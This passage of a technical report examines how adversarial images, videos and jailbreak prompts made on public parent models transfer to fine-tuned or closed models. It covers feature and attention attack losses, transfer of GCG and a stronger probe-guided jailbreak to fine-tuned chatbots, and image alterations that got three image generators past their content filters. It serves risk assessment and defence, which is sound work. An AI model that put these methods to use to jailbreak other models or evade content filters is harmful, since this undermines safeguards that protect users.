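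The team can conclude that, at this budget and with this method, this matched surrogate was much more dangerous to this victim than this unmatched one. It can also conclude that distortion alone explains little of the result, since random changes succeeded only 3% of the time. An attacker who submitted both versions of each photograph would succeed on 330, or 66%, only four points more than with the matched surrogate alone.

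The team cannot conclude that 62% of real attacks would succeed, because a real attacker may use another method or budget, or choose easier photographs. It also cannot attribute all 38 points to the shared parent, because the two surrogates could differ in other ways and the interval accounts only for the choice of photographs, not surrogates. To separate these effects, the team would need to test several surrogates of each kind and should report every rate alongside the average. The team also cannot treat 38 points as the benefit of hiding the firm's parent model, because an attacker might still identify it.

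Suppose a white-box attack fools the victim on 470 of the photographs but misses eight of the 310 that the matched attack got. The worst-case count, which includes every photograph where either attack succeeded, is then 478. The white-box attack did better overall, but its result alone understates the number of photographs on which the victim can be fooled.

### How definitions change the transfer rate

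Papers count successful transfers in different ways. Suppose, in the same invented test, that the altered photographs fool the matched surrogate itself on 400 of the 500, and that 290 of them fool both models. The same results then give five different rates:

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every wrong answer by the victim | 310 / 500 | 62% |
| Inputs that fool both models | 290 / 500 | 58% |
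| Inputs that fool both, among those that fool the surrogate | 290 / 400 | 72.5% |
| Victim's error rate divided by the surrogate's | 310 / 400 | 77.5% |
| Victim's error rate divided by its rate under white-box attack | 310 / 470 | 66% |

Arakelyan and colleagues use the first rate but don't exclude the victim's ordinary mistakes. If the team had started with 550 photographs, and the victim had misclassified the extra 50 both before and after the attack, this method would give 360 out of 550, or 65%.

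Tan and colleagues count a jailbreak only if it works on both the parent and the child. This isolates transfer more cleanly, but it leaves out prompts that fail on the parent and work on the child. A firm should count those prompts too, and report them separately, because fine-tuning may have weakened the child's refusals. The method also doesn't work for a feature-level attack on an encoder with no head, which gives no answer that could be wrong.

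The third rate is most relevant to an attacker who tests inputs on a surrogate and submits only those that work. Gangwal and Sharma use the fourth, the relative rate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues use the fifth to compare victims that differ in how hard they are to attack. A robust victim may have a low plain rate and a high normalised one, and the plain rate is closer to the actual risk for the firm that runs it.

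The word "targeted" can also cause confusion. Katzir and Elovici use "targeted transferability" for cases where the victim gives the same wrong label as the surrogate, even if the attacker didn't choose that label.

For its own decisions, the team should normally report the first rate on inputs that the victim handled correctly when clean. It can add the other rates to compare its result with a published one. Such comparisons are rough even when the definitions match. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out that the rate depends heavily on which victims the researchers chose.

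### Common errors and their signs

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Tuning the attack on the victim | The saved inputs work much less well on a copy of the victim retrained with a new random seed |
| Relying on one lucky surrogate | The rate changes sharply when the team retrains the surrogate or replaces it with a sibling |
| Testing only the model, without its surrounding system | The same files give a different rate when they go through the product's normal upload |
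| Mistaking distortion for transfer | Random changes do nearly as well as the attack |
| Stopping the attack too early | Doubling the number of steps raises the success rate |
| Reading a failed attack as proof of safety | The attack also fails at a very large budget, or on a model known to be vulnerable |

A retrained copy can also differ from the victim by chance, so a drop in the first row is a reason to check the test log, not proof that someone tuned the attack. The log should show that the team fixed every setting and then sent the victim a single batch of inputs.

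The last error is the easiest to make because a failed attack can look like evidence that the deployment is safe. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to keep raising the perturbation budget, which limits how much the attack can change each pixel, until the attack succeeds. An attacker who can change each pixel by half of the full colour range can turn any picture plain grey, so a classifier that still seems accurate at that budget is a sign of a broken test. Running the attack on an undefended version of the model, where it should succeed, is another useful check.

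Even a sound test with no successes leaves some risk. If none of 500 independently chosen inputs fools the victim, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/500, or 0.6%. At that rate, an attacker who submitted 5,000 inputs would expect 30 successes. The limit applies only to the attack the team ran, and a stronger one could succeed much more often.

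## What tests on image and video systems have found

### Attacks that need neither the task nor its labels

Many products built on a public image encoder do tasks other than classification, such as outlining objects, drawing boxes around them, writing captions or finding when a particular action happens in a video. No single label loss suits all of these outputs, but a feature-level attack can work against any of these products because it uses the clean image's features as its reference instead of a label.

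In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), Ban and Dong used a public model to make single patterns that would still work after someone fine-tuned the model. In *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024), Hu, Gu and colleagues used the same altered images across several kinds of task in attacks involving CLIP, a type of public model that learns to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. They call their study the first to show that adversarial weaknesses pass from foundation models to downstream ones, although Wang and colleagues had shown this for face and iris recognisers in 2018.

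Their method, patch representation misalignment, minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l}\sum_{p}\frac{f_l^{\,p}\cdot f_l'^{\,p}}{\lVert f_l^{\,p}\rVert\,\lVert f_l'^{\,p}\rVert}$$

Here $f_l^{\,p}$ is the vector that layer l of the encoder computes for patch p of the clean image, and $f_l'^{\,p}$ is the vector for the same patch of the altered image. Each term is a cosine, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A vision transformer that cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into patches 16 pixels wide has 196 patches, plus one token that summarises the whole image. Over 12 layers that gives 2,364 cosines, all equal to 1 before the attack starts.

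The loss covers every patch because the attacker doesn't know which part of the picture the victim's task depends on. Hu and colleagues tried joining all the patches into one vector and taking a single cosine similarity, but this worked less well. The loss covers every layer because downstream systems often use an encoder's intermediate features as well as its final ones. Attacking all layers did more damage than attacking only the last layer or a middle one.

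They chose the cosine because CLIP's training compares pictures with captions that way, so a vector's direction probably carries more meaning than its length. To check this, they repeated the attack on encoders with the same architecture that were trained to classify images instead. On a selection of segmentation models, the cosine method's advantage over one based on ordinary distance shrank from 23% to about 11%.

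A more recent attack disturbs attention, the step in a transformer that mixes information between patches. For each patch r, the network computes weights $A_{r,c}$ that set how much r draws on each patch c. The attack, described in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025), minimises the average product $A_{r,c}A'_{r,c}$ of the clean and altered weights over all pairs of patches in the last layer. Suppose a patch gives three patches the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The products add up to 0.54 for the unaltered image, but to 0.18 if the attack changes the weights to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so that the patch draws most on the one it drew on least before.

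Silva and colleagues combine this attention term with a second term that pushes the encoder's features away from their clean values. Which term works better depends on the task, so an attacker who doesn't know the task can use both. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, the feature term alone fooled an image classifier on 97.9% of images, and the attention term alone on 86.4%. The attention term did more damage to segmentation and depth estimation, which depend on the spatial relations between patches.

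### Damage to systems built on CLIP and DINOv2

Hu and colleagues used two CLIP encoders, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-L), to make altered images for an untargeted attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They sent no queries to the victim models while making the images, then tested them on more than 20 models across four tasks. The table shows some of the results.

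| Victim and its encoder | Measure | Clean | Attack made on ViT-B/16 | Attack made on ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN (ViT-B) | Segmentation overlap | 54.1 | 6.1 | 30.8 |
| ZegFormer (ViT-B) | Segmentation overlap | 41.3 | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| FC-CLIP (ConvNeXt-L) | Segmentation overlap | 57.0 | 24.8 | 0.9 |
| Detic (ViT-B/16) | Detection precision, familiar classes | 51.1 | 20.1 | 15.4 |
| LLaVA (ViT-L/14) | Caption similarity | 106.9 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
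| LLaVA (ViT-L/14) | Question-answering accuracy | 54.1 | 37.6 | 50.2 |

Segmentation overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. Caption similarity (CIDEr) measures how closely a caption resembles ones written by people. The measures have different scales, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

The best attack reduced object detectors' scores most on classes of object that had not appeared in their own training, leaving 14% of the clean score, compared with 29% on familiar classes. Hu and colleagues expected this because a detector relies more on CLIP's pretrained features for classes it was not trained on. The difference is good evidence that the attack works through the features the detector inherited from CLIP.

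The attacks harmed question answering least, with models keeping 67% of their clean accuracy on average. Hu and colleagues suggest that these models often learn to guess from the wording of the question and so depend less on the image. If so, products that share an encoder may not be equally exposed, because some tasks rely on the image more than others.

Silva and colleagues found similar damage in captioning. With a budget of 8/255, attack images made using a CLIP encoder reduced the caption similarity of BLIP-2, a public captioning model, from 129 to 7 on the scale in the table. Two earlier attacks, which also used text to make the images, reduced it to 88 and 98. Silva and colleagues also tested depth estimation, which predicts how far away each part of a scene is.

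The depth and segmentation models used DINOv2, another public image encoder. Knowing the task clearly helped the attacker in depth estimation, where the average error rose from 0.49 to 1.46 under the general attack and to 2.60 under one that used the depth model's own output. It did not help in segmentation. The overlap score fell from 42.0 to 0.8 under the general attack and to 1.0 under one designed for segmentation.

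### What fine-tuning changes in video models

The theorem in *From Pretrain to Pain* gives an expression for the gradient mismatch that fine-tuning creates between a parent and its child. Suppose the encoder has m blocks, and let $F_i$ be the matrix of derivatives of block i's output with respect to its input. Fine-tuning changes this matrix to $F_i + H_i$. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the final features, the theorem gives the difference between the best update for the child and the update computed on the parent as

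$$g\left[\prod_{i=1}^{m}(F_i + H_i) - \prod_{i=1}^{m}F_i\right]$$

with each product running from the last block back to the first. For two blocks, the bracket expands to $F_2H_1 + H_2F_1 + H_2H_1$. A change in one block therefore affects the whole gradient, because it multiplies the derivatives of all the others. With 12 blocks there are 4,095 such terms.

The theorem doesn't say how large the difference is, but we can derive a limit. Suppose no $F_i$ stretches a vector by more than a factor a, and no $H_i$ by more than a fraction η of that. The bracket then stretches a vector by at most

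$$a^m\left[(1+\eta)^m - 1\right].$$

The parent's product can stretch a vector by at most $a^m$. For 12 blocks, a 1% change in each limits the difference between the two models' products to 13% of $a^m$, and a 10% change limits it to 214%. Small changes can add up across a deep network, although in practice the terms may partly cancel. The theorem also assumes that both models have the same loss gradient and intermediate features, which fine-tuning would normally change too. If the firm freezes the encoder, only the head contributes to the difference, as in the earlier discussion of gradient alignment.

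The study then attacked four systems for temporal action detection, the task of finding which actions occur in a video and when. All four used VideoMAE, a public video encoder, and the attacker had only the original encoder. Three systems kept the encoder frozen, while the fourth, AdaTAD, fine-tuned it. The attack used a budget of 8/255 and only four steps.

A basic attack that pushed the features away from their clean values left the frozen systems with about 14% of their clean detection score and AdaTAD, the fine-tuned system, with 36%. The researchers' stronger attack reduced these figures to less than 1% and 8%. Fine-tuning gave some protection, but the stronger attack removed most of it. However, the study tested only one fine-tuned system, which also differed from the others in design. The study lists AdaTAD among parameter-efficient methods, so it may be closer to its parent than a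 fully fine-tuned model would be.

Most of the improvement came from a *contrastive* term, which makes the features of an altered frame less similar to those of the original frame than to those of other frames. Adding this term to the basic attack reduced the average score across the four systems from 9.9 to 1.4. Adding instead a term that makes neighbouring frames less alike reduced it only to 9.1, and all three terms together gave 1.2. Disrupting motion between frames seems to have mattered much less than making each frame resemble the wrong content.

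Attacks also transferred to chatbots that accept video. Videos altered using LanguageBind, a public encoder, turned 42.1% of Video-LLaVA's correct answers into wrong ones, averaged over 20 tasks. A simpler attack changed 29.5%. The stronger attack's success rate ranged from 7.7% on navigation questions to 79.0% on questions about fine-grained actions, so the average is a poor guide to the risk for a product that handles only one kind of question.

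### Surrogates with similar training but different weights

Hu and colleagues' results include many tests in which the victim can't have inherited the surrogate's weights, because the two encoders have different architectures. Five of the segmentation models had a ViT-B encoder and had learned from pixel-level labels. The attack made on ViT-B/16, which has the same architecture, reduced their average overlap score from 49.7 to 7.2. The attack made on ConvNeXt-L, which has a different architecture, was weaker but still reduced it to 16.9, about a third of the clean score.

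The advantage wasn't consistent. The ConvNeXt-L attack did more damage than the ViT-B/16 attack to ZegFormer and one other segmentation model with a ViT-B encoder. It also did more damage to all six object detectors, though none had a ConvNeXt encoder. ConvNeXt-L is a larger network, and a better surrogate may sometimes make up for being less closely related to the target. None of the captioning or question-answering models used the same encoder as either surrogate, but the ViT-B/16 attack did substantial damage to all of them.

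Like these victims, the surrogates had CLIP-style training on pictures and text. To test how much this mattered, Hu and colleagues made attacks on encoders with the same architecture but different training. Attacks made on encoders trained to classify images transferred much less well than those made on CLIP encoders. In these tests, similar training therefore helped the attacker more than similar architecture did.

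Not every attack transfers this way. For 99% of the pictures in one retrieval test, Silva and colleagues' method stopped CLIP from ranking a correct caption first, with a budget of 2/255. When they tested images made on a CLIP vision transformer against three other image-text models, the rate was only 2.4% to 6.4%, even though one of the three was also a CLIP model, built on a convolutional network. They conclude that transfer remains an open problem.

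Differences in method probably explain much of this gap. Silva and colleagues attacked attention only in the last layer. Hu and colleagues attacked every layer and randomly resized the image during the search, and their tests found that each choice made the attack stronger. They also used a budget four times as large as in Silva and colleagues' main retrieval tests.

These results also affect the choice of controls for a transfer test. In Gangwal and Sharma's work on merged models, the unmatched surrogate was another CLIP model, so its 40% success rate already included any contribution from similar training. A team testing a CLIP-based product should use at least two unmatched surrogates, one with CLIP-style training and one without. The difference in success rate between the parent and the other CLIP model shows roughly how much the exact parent adds, and the difference between the two unmatched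 models shows how much CLIP-style training adds.

### Closed production models

The most demanding test of how much the exact parent matters is on commercial models whose weights and lineage are secret. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used an ensemble of public CLIP models as surrogates and PGD as the attack method. Instead of pushing features away from their clean values, they moved them towards a target. If x is the altered image and t the target, they maximised

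$$\sum_{k}\cos\big(f_k(x), f_k(t)\big)$$

over the encoders $f_k$ in the ensemble, usually with a budget of 8/255. Adding the similarities across several encoders favours changes that work on all of them over changes that exploit a quirk of one. The target could be a picture or a phrase, because CLIP represents both in the same space.

In one experiment, researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events so that the encoders placed each closer to the phrase "fake news", then asked models five times whether each event was real. In another, they took a photograph of each of ten public figures and made nine altered versions, each resembling a different one of the other figures to the encoders. They then asked models who was shown in each of the 90 images.

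| Model | Called a real event fake | Named the attacker's chosen person | Failed to name the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | Excluded | Excluded |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | Excluded | Excluded |
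| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not tested | 22.2% | 84.4% |

Zhang and colleagues excluded GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 from the second experiment because these models refuse to identify people in photographs. They write that the attack fooled every model except Claude Opus 4.6 about the events in most cases, but their figure for Qwen 3.6 Plus is just under half. The last column counts any failure to name the right person, so it could include answers that named nobody. The lower figures for naming the chosen person are stronger evidence of transfer, because damage to the image alone seldom leads a model to name that person.

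The attack could also bypass content filters. Three image generators blocked all requests to edit ten explicit pictures. After Zhang and colleagues altered the pictures so that they looked like toys to the encoders, the generators allowed between 70% and 100% of the requests, depending on the generator and the kind of toy. The edited images still showed the explicit content. The researchers think the filter relied on the image's features while the generator preserved its visible content, though they could not inspect either component.

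The attacks often failed when the picture contained prominent text. Altering only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article fooled none of the models. Altering the whole screenshot worked better, except when the question told the model to read the article. For pictures of medicine boxes, Zhang and colleagues had to raise the budget to 32/255, which made the changes much easier to see. With that budget, five of six models described a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy as safe in all five attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the drug and gave the correct warning.

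Long answers sometimes revealed the attack by naming an object that wasn't in the picture. Some of the changes were visible even at 8/255, especially in high-resolution images. In the test with public figures, limiting the changes to 4/255 reduced the success rate for naming the chosen person almost to zero on every model.

Zhang and colleagues selected suitable sources and targets by hand, so their success rates don't estimate how often the attack would work on an arbitrary picture that a user uploads. They describe the rates as lower bounds because an attacker could test several altered images before using one. That description is reasonable if the attacker can choose the picture and the target freely.

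The video study found similar transfer to closed models. Videos altered using SigLIP, another public image-text encoder, changed 48.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers and 33.3% of GPT-5 mini's on an action-recognition task. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice that used in the study's other tests.

### Why hiding the parent may not help

Zhang and colleagues suggest that their attacks transfer because they alter concepts that many encoders represent similarly, rather than exploiting one model's decision boundaries. When they started from random pixels and optimised them towards a phrase about a famous person smoking, the resulting image contained fragments of the words and a recognisable figure holding a cigarette. They expect the same attacks to work on any model that represents images similarly enough to CLIP.

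They didn't test this explanation directly, and results from the closed models can't confirm it or rule it out, because the developers may have started from a public encoder, trained a new one on similar pictures and captions, or done something else. Hu and colleagues' evidence is more informative because the encoders are known. Together, the studies support the view that similar training can partly substitute for shared weights.

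Keeping the parent secret is less useful if the victim's encoder resembles CLIP, because an attacker who picks the wrong CLIP model may still do fairly well and so gains less from learning the right one. The earlier estimate of what disclosure adds depended on the difference between the success rates of matched and unmatched surrogates. Switching from one CLIP encoder to another offers limited protection for the same reason. A firm that trains its own encoder from random weights may also remain exposed if it uses the same kind of data and training objective as CLIP.

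The exact parent can still matter, because a surrogate close enough to the victim can turn serious damage into almost complete failure. FC-CLIP kept 24.8 points of segmentation overlap when the attack came from ViT-B/16, but only 0.9 when it came from an encoder with the same architecture as FC-CLIP's.

### Pretrained surrogates against commercial vision services

An earlier study of commercial image services, *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), had less clear results. It tested services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. The researchers made attacks on surrogate models, some trained from random weights and others from a model pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. For each task, they tested 180 combinations of surrogate and attack method on 200 photographs.

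They counted an attack as an untargeted success if the correct label was missing from the service's confident answers. They used "targeted" much as Katzir and Elovici did, to mean that the service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate. This is a weaker condition than the one in Zhang and colleagues' test with public figures.

The earlier finding that pretraining the surrogate helped only targeted attacks comes from object recognition, where the effects were small. Pretraining raised targeted success by about 2 percentage points and lowered untargeted success by 1.8 points. The researchers suggest that it gave the surrogate different decision boundaries from the service's but a more accurate representation of which direction leads towards each class. Targeted attacks depend more on that direction. For gender classification, which has only two possible answers, pretraining increased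 the success rate by 1.9 points for photographs of women and 1.3 points for photographs of men.

The difference between the tasks may come from how the surrogates were tuned. For object recognition, the researchers trained only the last layer of the pretrained surrogates, while for gender classification they trained all the weights, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the task from that of the tuning method. The study compared surrogates with and without a pretrained parent, but it also didn't measure how much more dangerous a surrogate would be if it had the same parent as the service.

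The choice of attack method affected success more than pretraining did. In object recognition, the untargeted success rate was about 7 percentage points higher with a single gradient step than with the study's reference method, which applies one fixed pattern to every image. The average untargeted success rate ranged from 6.4% on Alibaba's service to 23.2% on Google's.

Distortion alone may account for many of these successes. The researchers also tested random changes, made without gradients, that moved every colour value up or down by a tenth of its range (about 25/255, three times the common limit of 8/255). They tried up to 1,000 patterns on each photograph until one fooled the surrogate. With these changes, Google's service missed the correct label on 39.1% of images and Amazon's on 16.5%. Since nearly random noise caused that much error, a difference of 2 points between kinds of surrogate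 is weak evidence about shared features.

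## What tests on language and vision-language models have found

### Forty children of eight chatbots

Tan and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks made on a released chat model also work on models that firms might build from it. They took eight chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma and Baichuan families, and fine-tuned each separately on five public data sets, which produced 40 fine-tuned models. Two of the data sets contained general instructions, two contained programming tasks and one contained school mathematics. The training could change every weight but was light, with one pass over 8,000 to 80,000 examples at a low learning rate. The attacker had the parent's weights but no access to the fine-tuned model while making the prompts.

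The main test used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark. Both parent and child models refused nearly all AdvBench requests sent without an attack, so the children hadn't simply lost their safety training, as fine-tuned models sometimes do. Their refusals could still have become easier to overcome, which plain requests would not reveal.

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over each parent's five children. The standard attack is GCG, a widely used method that relies on a model's gradients.

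| Parent | Standard attack, made on the child itself | Standard attack, made on the parent | Standard attack, made on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B | Stronger attack, made on the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4 | 24.4 | 40.2 | 69.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8 | 12.4 | 1.4 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8 | 17.2 | 19.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 48.4 | 17.8 | 9.0 | 71.0 |
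| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.0 | 30.0 | 2.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 67.2 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 70.2 | 39.6 | 21.8 | 85.6 |

With the standard attack, prompts made on the parent succeeded against the child 22% of the time on average, compared with 50% for prompts made on the child. An attacker with only the parent's weights was therefore a little under half as successful as one with the child's.

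Prompts made on a child's own parent transferred much better than prompts made on an unrelated model. The fourth column gives a similar comparison, using one set of prompts made jointly on two models. For the seven parents not used to make them, these prompts worked 9% of the time on average, compared with 22% for prompts made on the child's own parent. For DeepSeek, however, the two-model prompts worked slightly more often.

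The lowest figure in that column, 0.6%, is for children of Llama 2 13B. Meta gave that model the same brand name as one of the sources but trained the two sizes separately, so they don't share weights. A firm assessing which attacks threaten its product should therefore look at the exact model it started from rather than the family name.

### A stronger attack and the value of the right parent

The stronger attack, which Tan and colleagues call Probe-Guided Projection, uses the parent's internal features to predict which prompts will transfer. Its success rate ranged from 62.6% on children of Llama 2 13B to 89.0% on children of DeepSeek 7B. On two other sets of harmful requests, the ranges were 54.4% to 88.2% and 68.8% to 93.4%.

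A prompt counts as a transfer only if it works on both the parent and the fine-tuned child, and the stronger attack did better on both. Standard prompts worked on the parent 48% of the time on average, and about 46% of those also worked on a child. For the stronger attack, the figures were about 95% and 80%.

The stronger transfer attack also did better than the standard direct attack on the children of all eight parents, but this shows only that the standard attack was too weak to serve as an upper limit on attack success. AutoDAN, another direct attack, beat the stronger transfer attack on the children of four of the eight parents and succeeded every time on the children of DeepSeek.

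The choice of method made a large difference even when the attacker's knowledge stayed the same. The researchers adapted 12 existing methods, including the standard attack, to start from the parent. Their success rates against DeepSeek's children ranged from 8.4% to 78.6%. A firm that tested a DeepSeek-based product with only one of the weaker methods could easily conclude that it was fairly safe.

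Having the parent's weights also helped much more than being able to query the child in attacks on children of Llama 2 7B. Two older methods that only query the child succeeded 0% to 5% of the time. The stronger attack succeeded 66% to 78% of the time using the parent and no queries, and 75% to 85% when it could also query the child. Newer query-based methods might narrow the gap.

The researchers then made prompts with the stronger attack on each parent and tested them on children of the other parents. Many of these unmatched pairs had success rates above 60%, although a child's own parent was usually still the best source. Prompts made on Llama 2 13B transferred poorly to other families' children, with an average success rate of about 37%. Prompts made on Qwen 7B worked better on a child of DeepSeek than on Qwen's own child.

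The right parent matters less with the stronger attack in relative terms, but about as much in percentage points. With the standard attack, it more than doubled the success rate, from 9% to 22%, a gain of about 13 points. With the stronger one, the matched average on the same kind of child was 75%, which is a quarter higher than an unmatched rate of 60%, or about 15 points. The firm is still worse off against the stronger attack, because hiding the parent can't bring the risk down to a low level if the unmatched rate is already 60%.

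These rates also depend on the judge. Two people read 50 answers that the judge had counted as successes, all from a child of Llama 2 7B tuned on general instructions. They found specific harmful content in 37 and vague or incomplete content in the other 13. The stronger attack had a 69% success rate on that child, so if the sample was typical, about 51% of the attack's prompts produced specific harmful content. The two readers didn't look for harmful answers that the judge had missed.

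### Predicting transfer from the parent's hidden states

The stronger attack relies on a finding about the parent's *hidden states*, which are the vectors of numbers that each layer computes as the model reads a prompt. Tan and colleagues trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on these vectors. If h is the hidden state for a prompt, the probe calculates

$$w \cdot h + b$$

and predicts that the prompt will transfer if the result is positive. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, using prompts that the researchers had already tried on some of the parent's children. They then tested the probe on a child they had left out.

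For Llama 2 7B, the probe's accuracy rose with depth and levelled off at about 75% or higher from around the 15th layer. It stayed at that level when the held-out child was the one tuned on mathematics, although the other children had been tuned only on general instructions and code. The other parents showed a similar pattern. Some of what determines whether a prompt will transfer therefore seems to be present in the parent before fine-tuning.

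The 75% figure may overstate how well the probe predicts transfer in particular. The "does not transfer" class can contain both prompts that worked on the parent but failed on the child and prompts that failed on the parent. Tan and colleagues call the probe's inputs successful jailbreaks, but the labelling procedure they describe doesn't exclude prompts that failed on the parent.

On Llama 2 7B, standard prompts worked on the parent about 45% of the time and on both the parent and the child about 24% of the time. A classifier that could tell only whether a prompt worked on the parent would therefore predict transfer correctly for about 79% of prompts, without any information about fine-tuning. It would be wrong about the 21% that worked on the parent but failed on the child.

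The stronger attack's results are better evidence, because the share of successful prompts that still worked after fine-tuning rose from 46% to 80%. But prompts that overcome the parent's refusals by a wide margin may transfer better regardless of how the attacker found them, which could also explain the increase.

### Adapters, preference training and changes at deployment

Tan and colleagues next tested whether other ways of preparing a model would stop the stronger attack. They used children tuned on one of the general instruction sets, again from all eight parents.

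| How the child was prepared | Average success | Range across parents |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, weights stored in 16 bits | 75.1% | 62–83% |
| Low-rank adapters | 77.0% | 66–85% |
| Full fine-tuning, then preference training | 66.9% | 54–76% |
| Full fine-tuning, weights rounded to 8 bits | 76.3% | 62–86% |
| Full fine-tuning, weights rounded to 4 bits | 73.5% | 57–82% |
| Full fine-tuning, with a watermark | 75.9% | 64–85% |

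The watermark slightly favours some words so that software can later recognise the model's text. It doesn't alter the weights, so there was little reason to expect it to stop a jailbreak. Rounding the weights had no consistent effect either.

Attacks succeeded at almost the same rate against models tuned with adapters as against fully fine-tuned ones, even though the adapters had only about 0.06% as many parameters as the full model. In the image results, adapted models were more exposed than fully fine-tuned ones. The results probably differ because full fine-tuning was so light in this test that both kinds of model stayed close to the parent.

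Each rate for a single child comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of roughly 4 percentage points, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. The drop after preference training is more convincing because it appeared for all eight parents and ranged from 5 to 13 points. The training rewarded answers that scored highly on a public model of human preferences, and penalised the child for moving far from its starting point. Training aimed directly at refusing jailbreaks could have a different effect.

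The attack worked on smaller models too, with success rates of 58% to 85% on children of three parents with 1.1 to 3 billion parameters. On two 70-billion-parameter parents, the rates were 52% to 64%, but the researchers tuned those only with adapters and acknowledge that the results may not hold for full fine-tuning at that size.

For one parent and data set, the success rate also stayed roughly stable when the learning rate and the number of passes over the data were varied. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one training recipe. But the training tested was still very different from the months of further training that a large company might do on private data.

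All the parent models had already received safety training, so these tests don't cover a firm that starts from a raw base model and trains it to refuse harmful requests. The parents also date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are not estimates for products built on newer models.

### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

Many chatbots also accept images, which attackers can use as well as text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested image attacks on more than 40 open models, including 18 they released themselves. Each model joins an image encoder to a language model through a connector, the small network called a projector earlier in this report.

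The researchers looked for a single image that would make a model comply with many harmful requests. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the answers were. They attacked 30 models one at a time and succeeded every time, but the images had little or no effect on models other than the one attacked. Sharing an image encoder or a language model with the attacked model made no difference.

Attacking several models at once, which often helps attacks transfer between image classifiers, didn't make these images transfer to other models. The researchers made one image for each of three groups of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its group and on none outside it. Finding an image that worked on all eight took about as many steps as finding one for a single model.

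They then tried pairs of models that had much more in common:

- **Same starting weights, more training data.** Four models began with the same encoder, language model and untrained connector, and learned from overlapping data. An image made on the first raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first model.
- **Same starting weights, different order of training.** Some developers train the connector alone before training it together with the language model, while others train both together from the start. An image made on a model trained in one stage did not transfer to its two-stage counterpart.
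- **The same model after more training.** An image made on a model after one pass over its training data lost its effect as training continued. By the third pass, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% that the model scored without an attack.

Transfer became strong when the researchers attacked eight close relatives of the target together. The scores came close to the maximum for every target except the two-stage model, for which they again found no transfer. Attacking two relatives worked better than attacking one, and attacking eight worked better still.

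Schaeffer and colleagues stress that their serious effort at such attacks mostly failed, but that this does not show the attacks are impossible. They suggest that an image may give the attacker too much freedom. A text attack that chooses 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about $10^{104}$ possibilities, whereas an unrestricted image of 512 by 512 pixels has about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$. With so many, the search can easily find an image that exploits peculiarities of the models under attack.

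The number of options an attacker has can't be the whole explanation. Attacks that change each color value in an image by at most 8/255 often transfer between image classifiers, even though there are about $10^{185{,}000}$ ways to alter a 224-by-224-pixel image within that limit.

### Why the text and image results can both hold

In the text experiments, child models such as those of Llama 2 started with all of their parent's weights, including the table that turns tokens into vectors, so a prompt went through nearly the same computation in parent and child from the first step. Most of the vision-language models shared only some of their parts, and an image had to pass through a separately trained connector, which Gupta and colleagues identified as the obstacle to transfer.

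The exceptions support this explanation. Image jailbreaks began to transfer when the models also started with the same connector. They again failed to transfer when one model's connector was trained separately first, which Schaeffer and colleagues compare to using a different starting point. Neither training recipe changed the image encoder, so the failure must have come from the connector, the language model or how the two fitted together.

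How much the models changed after they separated probably mattered too. The chatbots were already finished when they received one light round of extra training. The vision-language models were still learning to use images after a single pass over their data, and their connectors had started from random weights. A second or third pass could easily change the connection between image and text more than light fine-tuning changes a finished chatbot.

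A 50% result in one study is also not equivalent to 50% in the other, because Tan and colleagues counted the prompts that worked, while Schaeffer and colleagues averaged a score for harmful and useful answers. The overall pattern can be compared more reliably. Transfer was greatest when models shared a starting point and had changed little since.

### Fine-tuned vision-language models

A later study, *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tested image jailbreaks on children of a complete vision-language model, which is closer to what a firm would deploy. It used Qwen2-VL models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned different parts of each model on 3,927 examples designed to improve its safety, then attacked the children with images made on the parent.

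The table gives success rates for the 7-billion-parameter model. The ordinary images come from a PGD attack.

| Parts fine-tuned | Altered text only | Ordinary image, budget 16/255 | Ordinary image, no budget | Simulated Ensemble Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the parent itself) | 15.0% | 84.7% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Language model | 2.3% | 41.2% | 43.1% | 93.1% |
| Language model and connector | 1.5% | 42.8% | 46.3% | 92.6% |
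| Language model and encoder | 1.9% | 0% | 0% | 89.2% |
| Everything | 1.9% | 0% | 0% | 86.5% |

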